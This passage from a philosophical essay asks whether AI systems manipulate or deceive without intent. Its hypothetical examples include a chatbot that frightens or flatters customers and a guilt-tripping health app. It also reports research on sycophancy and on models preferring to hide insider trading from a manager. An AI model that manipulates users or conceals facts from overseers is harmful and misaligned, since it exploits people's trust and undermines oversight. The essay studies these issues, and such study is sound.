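3. The chatbot came up with the line by chance, the line sold tyres, and training made it a habit. Nothing in the model plans to frighten anyone.
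4. Another model's training rewarded only accurate answers. The garage tells it to sell as many tyres as it can, and it works out that a customer who has mentioned her baby will buy if it frightens her.
5. The chatbot uses the line out of habit, as in the third case, but by now customers have heard it so often that it affects nobody.

The table shows whether each idea, used alone, would classify the case as manipulation.

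| Case | Effects | Incentives | Plans | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accidental effect | Yes | No | No | No |
| 2. Incentive that training never acted on | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Reinforced tactic with no plan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4. Planned tactic, never reinforced | Yes, if it works | No | Yes | Yes, if the plan counts as an intention |
| 5. Reinforced tactic that no longer works | No | Yes, going by the original training | No | Yes |

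The last three columns apply only if the influence is manipulative, because none of these ideas separates good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues mention a system that orders mathematics exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without one. Ward and colleagues describe a video recommender that can keep a viewer watching with either addictive videos or ones that suit her tastes. By their definition, it intends her to watch in both cases.

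#### Accidents and worn-out tactics

Effects and function differ in the first and last cases. Someone who cares only about effects could accept the first verdict, since the customer has wasted his money whatever the reason. But the chatbot will give its address to the next customer without frightening him, and nothing in its behaviour needs correcting. An effects-based definition can avoid this result by counting only the effects that a statement tends to have on people in general, but it would still include the pharmacist whose toothache regularly frightens customers.

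If we judge by effects, the line in the last case stopped being manipulative when customers grew tired of it. That may be all a regulator needs to know for now. But it doesn't explain why the chatbot still talks about people's children, and a customer who has never heard the line may still buy tyres because of it.

#### Incentives that training acted on

An incentive may not influence what a system does. Carroll and colleagues give several reasons, including too little data, too little training, and a training process that settles on a different strategy. With too little training, the chatbot never produced the manipulative line during training, so training could not reinforce it. The incentive is still a reason to test the chatbot again after its next round of training. Manipulative behaviour can also occur without an incentive. A model with random weights could in principle produce a perfect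 guilt trip, though the chance is tiny.

The harder case is the first time the chatbot uses the line. The incentive exists, and the line does harm. But Carroll and colleagues think that if the chatbot was only trying out replies at random, it seems to have behaved manipulatively by accident. They take this as a reason to include intent in a definition of manipulation, although they say there is no agreed way to measure intent.

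The functional account can exclude the accident without mentioning intent, because the first use has no history of success. A manipulative function in a trained model is roughly an incentive that training has acted on, and this seems to be the clearest thing function adds to incentives.

#### Habits without plans

Ward and colleagues also test for intention behaviourally, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system changes what it does. They apply this test to a program that other researchers had trained to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end. By this test, it never intended to get the coin. But training had favoured running right because that was how the program reached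 the coin, so getting the coin was the function of running right.

The tyre chatbot may be similar. If it keeps mentioning the children after the customer says she has already ordered new tyres, it doesn't intend the sale, even though the line exists because it produced sales. If it stops, the behavioural test suggests that it did intend the sale. But a habit triggered only by customers who haven't yet bought tyres would also pass the test, and Ward and colleagues accept that their behavioural definition may ascribe intentions to a very broad range of systems.

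Ward and colleagues also report a test result that is hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this result means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. They suggest that the extra sentence may instead have helped the model recognize what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

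Thormann excludes habits from strategic deception. He compares some sycophancy to an opossum playing dead when afraid. The model may agree with users only because contradicting them earned bad ratings, without any internal state directed at the users' beliefs. *Behavioral and Strategic Deception in Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes misleading outputs that are artefacts of training from those a model selects as a means to an end.

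Function also helps to distinguish between AI systems. A chatbot that repeats a popular myth about the brain and one that frightens customers into buying tyres may both lack plans, but only the second has a habit that training favoured because it influenced people. Better training texts may be enough to correct the first chatbot, while the second will probably need a different reward. On Dung's account, the second might also have a goal, if ascribing one helps to predict what it does.

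#### Plans without a history

In the fourth case, the functional account depends on a rival theory. Training never favoured frightening people, and the garage asked only for sales, so the tactic can get a manipulative function only from the model's own plan. We need a theory like Ward's or Thormann's to decide whether the model has a plan.

Thormann's theory in turn depends on history, because he says that his belief-like and desire-like states must have etiological functions, which can come from training or from designers' intentions. This lets him say that a state can malfunction, as when a system represents something false as true. Anyone who denies that training can create functions would therefore have to reject his account of current language models as well. Thormann applies the history to the states inside the model, while the functional account applies it to the tactic itself.

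A system's plans can also show how well it adapts to different people, which the history of a tactic may not. Thormann argues that a system capable of strategic deception is more dangerous than one with a few fixed tricks because it can adjust to what its listener knows and believes. A chatbot that only has a habit of appealing to customers' feelings about their children, for example, may be unable to manipulate a customer who has none.

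### Honest mistakes that persuade

Thormann objects that definitions that leave out what the deceiver believes cannot exclude honest mistakes. In his example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone shows Tuesday. She tells John to hurry for their Tuesday seminar, and he mocks her for not knowing the days of the week. She hates being mocked, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday.

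Mary has made a mistake and has not deceived anyone. But her statement moved John away from what he would believe with full information, so it is deceptive by Tarsney's test. It also meets Dung's minimal condition, since she caused John to believe something false because that belief would stop him mocking her. Thormann adds a similar case in which a language model has learned from internet forums the false claim that there is a seahorse emoji. When a user doubts the claim, the model convinces her by linking to one of the forums.

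Thormann argues that neither Tarsney's definition nor Dung's can easily be turned into a definition of strategic deception. He doesn't claim to have refuted either philosopher, since Tarsney was defining deceptive statements and Dung a minimal capacity for deception. Dung also agrees that in a system with beliefs, those beliefs matter more to deception than whether its behaviour serves its goals.

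On a historical account of function, the objection doesn't seem to apply to Mary's case. People show each other calendars and phones because this usually settles what day it is, and the rare occasions when the date is wrong don't explain the habit. Her intention doesn't give her behaviour the function of misleading either, since she means to correct John.

Whether a model's habit of adding links to its answers has a manipulative function depends on why training favoured it. If users rewarded links because links usually helped them check an answer, a false belief that results from a link is a by-product. If training favoured links to unreliable forums because they stopped users from objecting to wrong answers, the habit has the function of misleading people, even though the model represents its answer as true.

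Thormann mentions a more troubling possibility, that a model trained to satisfy users might come to represent all their ideas as works of genius because doing so was useful. Its praise for the nurse's head for business would then be sincere in his sense, and so not strategically deceptive. On the functional account, it could still be manipulative if training kept the representation because of how the resulting praise swayed people. A human parallel is a salesman who has talked himself into believing in a worthless product.

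A narrower form of the objection therefore applies to the historical account, because that account allows sincere manipulation. This is probably acceptable, since the model's mistake survived because it persuaded people and so isn't *merely* a mistake. Someone who thinks that a deceiver must know the truth will disagree. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which warns AI researchers against careless use of mentalistic language, holds that deception requires an agent to mislead another while privately keeping an accurate picture of the truth.

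### Does it matter who supplied the strategy?

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, warns against inferring deceit from outputs alone. He imagines a system that tosses two coins, one to decide whether to trade on inside information and the other to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit even though nothing selected the false report for its effect on anyone.

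To look for real deceit, he had two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play a trading system that had acted on a secret tip about a merger. He measured how strongly they favoured hiding the tip from their manager. This preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager didn't know about the tip than when the manager did. The effect depended heavily on wording, at 59 and 25 points when he phrased the questions positively but only 8 and 1 when he phrased them negatively.

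The models' preferences therefore depended partly on whether a false report could mislead anyone. This supports the predictive reading of the explanatory condition better than the historical one. Training might have rewarded concealing the truth from people who didn't know it, but the models could equally have learned from stories that it is useless to lie to someone who already knows the truth.

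In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the models a goal and a motive for concealment, and in one condition he also told them to conceal the source. That instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. He concludes that we still don't know where a strategy comes from when the prompt doesn't supply it.

He asks where a deceptive objective came from because he wants to know whether it is the model's own. If it came from a prompt or from training data, he sees no evidence of agency. The functional account allows a function to come from outside the system. The tyre chatbot's line about children, for example, gets its function from customers' reactions.

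The two approaches can also differ on a single false answer. Suppose training makes a model give a false answer 10% of the time instead of 1%, because that answer fools raters. The model still favours the truth by nine to one, so Shkolnikov would treat a false answer as an accident of random sampling, not a sign of the model's preference. But if training left the original 1% in place, about nine in ten of the false answers occur because earlier ones fooled raters, so the habit of sometimes giving that answer is manipulative on the functional account.

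### Is "manipulation" the right word?

Someone who finds the functional category useful might still want another name for it, because recent definitions of manipulation still use the language of purpose. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as influencing a person's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone "in order to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding". "In order to" could refer to a function, as it does when we say that a frog detects dark specks in order to catch flies. "Deliberately" is much harder to read that way, and taken literally it excludes the tyre chatbot's habit.

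One option Pepp and colleagues consider in *Manipulative Machines* (2022) is to treat calling machines manipulative as useful loose talk. When we say that a printer hates us, everyone understands that it keeps jamming. Calling an algorithm manipulative could likewise be not literally true but still warn people that it affects them much as a manipulator would.

This option doesn't require changing the meaning of any word, but a loose comparison leaves open which similarities matter. For example, the streak of mud that Jane mistakes for a crack also affects her much as a trickster might. A defender could reply that the comparison is apt only when an influence bypasses someone's reasoning and exists because it does so. The functional definition would then state when the loose talk is appropriate, and the remaining dispute would mostly be about whether such an influence is literally manipulative.

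Loose talk also causes problems when researchers need to distinguish between cases. Thormann (2026) argues in a set of slides that researchers' language about deceptive intent is "more than loose talk", because they use it to separate strategic deception from hallucination and conditioned habits. If "deliberately" sometimes means that a model planned an influence and sometimes only that training reinforced it, two teams could report the same rate of manipulation but have measured different things.

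Pepp and colleagues tentatively favour the other option, which is to change the concept to make better sense of machine manipulation. Philosophers call this an *ameliorative* approach, one that starts from what we need a concept for and looks for the definition that best serves that purpose. Pepp and colleagues think a concept without an intention requirement would help us identify systematic sources of bad influence.

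There is a good case for this, because a manipulative function, much like an intention, helps us find sources of influence that will keep causing trouble. People learn to recognise manipulators partly because a manipulator is likely to try again, and a system that has learned to frighten customers is dangerous for the same reason. By contrast, the customer who panicked at the garage's address was unlucky, and warning others about the address would be pointless.

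The objection to the ameliorative approach is that it changes the subject. Poisoning doesn't require a poisoner, since people get food poisoning from shellfish, but murder does require a murderer. A scientist who defined "murder" to include deaths from viruses would no longer be talking about murder, however useful the new category was. If manipulation is like murder in this respect, the ameliorative approach doesn't answer the question people are asking when they wonder whether a chatbot has manipulated them.

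Ordinary usage partly supports both sides. We call small children manipulative before they can form complicated plans, which makes manipulation look more like poisoning. But when we call an adult manipulative, we usually mean that she is responsible for doing something wrong. The essay for Cardiff University separates manipulation from responsibility. It identifies the algorithm itself as the manipulator but places the duty to take precautions on the companies that release it. Someone who hears only that "the algorithm manipulated her" may conclude that the company is not responsible.

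The charge is therefore strongest against using the new concept while keeping the old implications about blame. The change would be easier to defend if those implications were dropped, as biologists did in a similar way when they began to call ants altruistic. Saying "manipulative function" instead of "manipulation" would make the implications easier to drop.

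## Is a manipulative function enough to make influence wrong?

If the chatbot's flattery has a manipulative function that nobody intended, it is unclear whether the nurse was wronged or just unlucky. Comparing her case with one in which manipulation does some good helps clarify this.

A retired bus driver has high blood pressure, but he feels well and often skips his tablets. A language model writes the reminders in his health app, and software keeps the ones that get the most people to log a dose. After some months, he receives one that reads, "Are you going to let your daughter down again?" He feels ashamed and takes his tablet, which lowers his risk of a stroke. Messages like this survived because they made people feel guilty, and the guilt would work just as well if the tablets were useless. The reminder therefore has a manipulative function, although nobody at the company chose the tactic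 or has read the message.

### Three moral claims

Calling an influence wrong can mean at least three things:

1. **It is bad for the person.** It leaves her worse off.
2. **It wrongs the person.** It denies her something she had a right to, so she has a complaint that goes beyond any loss.
3. **Someone acted wrongly.** There is an agent who should have done something else.

A hailstorm that ruins a farmer's crop harms him but doesn't wrong him. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary acts wrongly and wrongs the friend, even if the friend never suffers for it. It may also be possible to wrong a person without anyone acting wrongly. Suppose a court sends an innocent woman to prison after a fair trial in which the police, lawyers and jury all did their jobs well. She has a serious complaint, but perhaps not against any of them.

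In an abstract published by Stockholm University, Peter Vallentyne says that we wrong a person when we infringe her rights. On the most common account, we infringe a right if we intrude on what it protects without the holder's consent. On a rival account, the intrusion must go against her interests. Vallentyne defends a hybrid that considers her interests, her actual consent and what she would have consented to.

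Suppose the bus driver has a right that others not play on his feelings. If rights protect his choices, the reminder infringes this right unless he agreed to such messages. If rights protect his interests, it probably doesn't, because the reminder is good for him.

### Functional norms and moral norms

A manipulative function doesn't by itself establish any of the three claims. A heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, but it does nothing wrong. A cuckoo chick does nothing wrong either, even though it seriously harms the reed warblers that raise it. It pushes their eggs out of the nest, then begs with a call so rapid that it sounds like a whole brood, and the warblers wear themselves out feeding it. The call exists because it exploits the parents' responses, so a chick that begs well is fulfilling its function.

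The chatbot's flattery performs its function when it wins over a worried customer and fails when she sees through it, so here the functional norm even conflicts with the moral one. Moral criticism of the flattery therefore needs a further premise.

Defining manipulation as wrongful influence would give us that premise without argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Wood objects that moral arguments should identify facts that give us reasons to condemn something, and that words like "manipulation" are more useful if they refer to such facts. Jongepier and Klenk explain in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* that "it manipulates people" seems an informative answer to the question of what is wrong with social media. It would be much less informative if "manipulate" already meant influencing someone wrongly. Wood also describes a politician who silences a heckler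 by skilful manipulation instead of calling security, and we might even praise the politician for this.

Manipulation could still be *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, though other considerations can outweigh that reason. For example, an interrogator may be right to manipulate a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb, but finding out honestly would have been better. Or manipulation might only be *prima facie* wrong, meaning that we should presume it is wrong, but some circumstances cancel the presumption completely, as with a feint in football. Marcia Baron combines these views, as she thinks that the presumption sometimes disappears and that other considerations can outweigh it even where it remains.

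Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, denies that manipulation is even pro tanto wrong. He argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. His broad concept of manipulation includes soothing someone's insecurities to make a conversation go more smoothly.

The functional definition is narrower, but it faces the same challenge. Suppose a magician refines her patter over hundreds of shows, keeping the jokes that stop people from watching her left hand. The patter has a manipulative function, but it wrongs nobody, because her audience has paid to be fooled. So a manipulative function isn't enough to make influence wrong when people have agreed to it. It is harder to say whether it is enough when people haven't agreed, as the nurse hasn't.

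### Harm and mistakes

Harm is the easiest explanation to apply to machines, because the nurse loses her savings whether or not the chatbot intended anything. But harm alone supports only the first claim. An honest reply based on outdated property law could have cost her just as much. Harm also can't explain what might be wrong with the bus driver's reminder, which benefits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that few, if any, people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target.

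In a 2025 book, Robert Noggle argues that manipulation works by inducing mistakes and is bad because mistakes are bad. This explanation doesn't need an intending agent either, since a mistake is just as bad when software causes it. But it applies equally to the streak of mud that Jane mistook for a crack. It may also fail to explain why people often experience manipulation as a violation.

*Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives a less obvious reason, which concerns people's welfare. Manipulation replaces people's choices about their own lives, which they probably know more about, with the choices of outsiders who probably lack important information. Training doesn't choose anything, but a tactic that works regardless of a person's reasons also can't take account of what she knows. The nurse had noticed a real problem with the lease, and a habit the system learned from what pleased other customers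 led her to ignore it.

The same reason counts against the bus driver's reminder. Suppose 100 users have skipped a tablet. Ninety of them forgot or didn't bother, and ten stopped because the tablets made them dizzy on the stairs, which they should discuss with a doctor. A reminder that explains what the tablets do persuades half of the ninety and none of the ten. Guilt works on 70% of each group. Compared with the explanation, guilt gets

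- 63 − 45 = 18 more people to take tablets they need, and
- 7 − 0 = 7 more people to take tablets they had good reason to question.

Whether guilt does more good than harm depends on how serious missed doses and falls are. An app that counts only logged doses would treat all 25 as successes.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is roughly the ability to run your life by your own judgement. A fever can reduce it without an agent, so presumably software can too. The nurse had a sensible doubt, and the flattery made her less able to act on it.

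Sarah Buss doubts that autonomy has much to do with why manipulation is wrong. She points out that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices, and that much manipulation is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. One reply is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the ends they have chosen. The nurse chose to sign the lease, but that choice defeated her aim of investing her savings well. Neither Buss's argument nor this reply depends on the manipulator's state of mind, so both apply to chatbots as much as to people.

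The bus driver's case is harder if he downloaded the app because he wanted help sticking to his treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. He seems to be supporting her autonomy, but it would still have been better to help her in some other way. Defenders of the autonomy explanation can say that Irving, like the app, briefly reduces a person's autonomy to protect it in the long run. This defence is much weaker if the driver never wanted the app and his insurer made him install it.

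The autonomy explanation can therefore explain what is bad about an influence that nobody intended. But a fever can reduce a person's autonomy without wronging them, so a loss of autonomy isn't enough to establish the second claim. We would also have to show that someone, or something, had a duty to respect the nurse's autonomy.

### People as things to be operated

Claudia Mills says that a manipulator is interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". A bad reason may serve his purpose as well as a good one, or better. This almost literally describes training on approval, since a thumbs-up makes a reply more likely whether the reply gave the user a good reason or a bad one. Philosophers influenced by Kant think manipulation is wrong because it means operating a person like a device instead of reasoning with her.

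Massimo Renzo develops this idea. On his view, manipulators take over their victims' ability to act for reasons and use it for their own ends, rather than bypassing it. Much of this fits the nurse, who used her own judgement after the flattery had distorted it. But if the chatbot has no ends, it can't use her as a means to them. Her approval did serve the company's ends, but Renzo's manipulators interfere intentionally and the company didn't.

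Perhaps a function can take the place of an end, because training used customers' judgement to produce approval. But the cuckoo uses the warblers' parental care in much the same way. A Kantian can reply that the nurse, unlike a warbler, is a person and has a right to respect. This difference between the victims is important, but it doesn't show that the chatbot can owe anyone respect.

Renzo also thinks that manipulating someone for her own good is disrespectful. If I manipulate you into achieving one of your goals, I still don't leave you free to decide whether and how to pursue it. In one way, this fits the health app better than the chatbot, because the app's designers want people to take their tablets, even though they never chose guilt as the method. Nobody at the chatbot's company wanted the nurse to sign a bad lease.

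### Can a machine's concern be insufficient?

Baron's account of the manipulator's state of mind and the idea of disrespect both involve an attitude towards the other person. Klenk tries to avoid this by asking whether the aim of revealing reasons explains the choice of means. In this sense, indifference to revealing reasons is a fact about why a system produces its outputs, so a machine can be indifferent.

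But lacking concern is different from having *insufficient* concern. A kettle has no concern for anyone's judgement, and we don't criticise it for that. Concern is insufficient only when more is required, and it is odd to require concern of a thing that can't have any. Klenk acknowledges this difficulty. He had argued that technology's inability to care about our reasons supports calling it manipulative, but by 2022 he thought it might instead mean that technology is neither manipulative nor non-manipulative.

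One answer is that a product can fall short of a requirement that applies to the people who supply it. A ladder has no duties, but it can be insufficiently stable because its seller owes the buyer something safe to stand on. Similarly, a chatbot that gives financial advice may be insufficiently responsive to reasons. This fits Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of a relationship. A company that offers advice gives its customers grounds to expect answers that address their questions. But this answer explains "insufficient" only by appealing to people's duties.

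Another answer is that some AI systems may themselves be subject to such requirements. A model that can explain why guilt trips are wrong, and stops using them when someone objects, has little in common with a simple tool such as a kettle. Whether it can owe people concern depends on what moral agency requires, which a theory of function doesn't settle.

Concern for someone's welfare may not be enough either. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, points out that parents, and designers who steer people towards beneficial choices, may care whether people have reasons to do something without caring whether their methods reveal those reasons. The health company is in this position. Klenk calls such influence manipulative but suspects it is often permissible, as when parents deal with young children.

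A doctor is a better comparison, because the bus driver isn't a child. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he agrees in order to stay on good terms with her. They count this as manipulation, even though the drug is medically necessary.

### Starting from the person manipulated

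Klenk also offers an account that starts from the person manipulated: behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the relevant way. For example, Iago tricks Othello into believing that his wife Desdemona has been unfaithful, and Othello kills her. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, the killing would have been just as tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello could still complain about how Iago led him to believe it.

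The words "in the relevant way" exclude cases where an injustice leads to behaviour without making it manipulated. In an example from David Enoch, a kidnapper locks a woman in a cellar with almost nothing but a piano, and she comes to love playing it. Klenk says her love of the piano is not manipulated, because she would have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice.

An injustice can exist without any particular person keeping it going. For example, before people had a shared concept of sexual harassment, women who experienced it found it hard to understand what was happening to them or explain it to others. Klenk concludes that technology can contribute to an injustice, and so to manipulated behaviour, without intending anything.

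Suppose the nurse was entitled to advice that didn't exploit her wish to feel clever. Then an injustice explains why she signed, and we can say she was wronged without finding anyone who acted wrongly. The bus driver may also have suffered an injustice, though a smaller one. Klenk allows that some injustices are trivial and that manipulated behaviour can be acceptable overall.

It is harder to say where these entitlements come from. In Othello's case, the injustice is Iago's negligent influence. If a machine can't be negligent, we have to find a different injustice. Klenk suggests assuming that people are entitled to the truth, but the chatbot's most serious failing was leaving out the lease. He accepts that his account needs a theory of justice to determine which influences violate people's rights.

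Sophie Gibert's view has a similar gap. She argues that manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, never simply because it is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that she must find such a right in every clearly wrongful case, and that we need independent reasons to believe the right exists.

Klenk's account may also cover too much. He says that if low underpasses keep some citizens from reaching a public beach they are entitled to use, the city's architecture manipulates them. It seems more natural to say the underpasses obstruct them, because they may be reasoning well about how to get there. The functional definition excludes such cases because it requires an influence that bypasses or degrades people's reasoning. But the definition doesn't explain why such an influence would be unjust.

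### Is function ever enough?

The best argument that function can be enough starts from how the nurse might feel when she finds out why the chatbot flattered her. If the reply had just been a mistake about the law, she could put her loss down to bad luck. But the reply exists because similar replies got other people to ignore their doubts. She would naturally resent this, and her resentment doesn't seem to depend on whether the chatbot has a mind. Like the innocent prisoner, she may have a complaint even if nobody acted wrongly. The bus driver has a milder complaint of the same kind, since the app made him feel ashamed instead of giving him a reason. On this view, a manipulative function is always enough for a pro tanto wrong, unless the person has agreed to the influence.

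The best argument that a manipulative function isn't enough to make influence wrong is a case with the same function and no people behind it. A hypothetical virus makes people trust strangers more than they should. It evolved this effect because trusting people stand closer together, which helps the virus spread. Some of its victims lose their savings to swindlers. The effect meets both conditions of the functional definition, and the victims are persons who never agreed to it, but the virus doesn't wrong them any more than flu does.

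The virus seems to be a counterexample to the claim that function alone is enough. If we say that it wrongs its victims, it is hard to see what "wrong" adds to "harm". More plausibly, the chatbot differs from the virus because people built it, offered its advice to customers and could have checked what its training rewarded. The innocent prisoner likewise has a claim against the state that imprisoned her. But these facts about people and institutions don't follow from the function.

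On a middle view, a manipulative function makes an influence objectionable, but blame requires an agent. "Objectionable" has to mean more than "bad", since flu is bad but not objectionable. It could mean there is a reason not to expose people to the influence without their agreement, even if it benefits them. Only someone who can act on that reason can be at fault for ignoring it. This includes the people who build or release a system, and perhaps the system itself if it can understand such reasons.

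On this view, the flattery was bad for the nurse. She was also wronged if the company owed its customers advice that didn't persuade them through flattery. It plausibly did, because it invited them to rely on its chatbot. Whether anyone acted wrongly depends on what the designers knew or should have found out.

The way people apologise gives some support to this separation. Jongepier and Klenk report Baron's observation that it sounds strange to apologise for manipulating someone while adding that you didn't realise you were doing it. Baron thinks this is because manipulation can't be unintentional. But it doesn't sound strange for a company to apologise for its chatbot manipulating a customer and add that it hadn't realised this was happening. The company is taking responsibility for an influence it didn't intend.

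Sometimes nobody will be to blame for what has already happened. Klenk accepts that his account can leave this gap, and thinks we should focus on the responsibility to prevent future manipulation. For the health app, that responsibility becomes specific once someone at the company reads the reminders. The company can compare the guilt message with one that explains the risk of a stroke. If the explanation works about as well, the guilt message will be hard to justify. If the guilt message works much better, the company can ask users whether they want such messages, and for those who agree, the reminder becomes more like the magician's patter. Preventing strokes might justify sending it to the others too, but the company would then be manipulating them on purpose.
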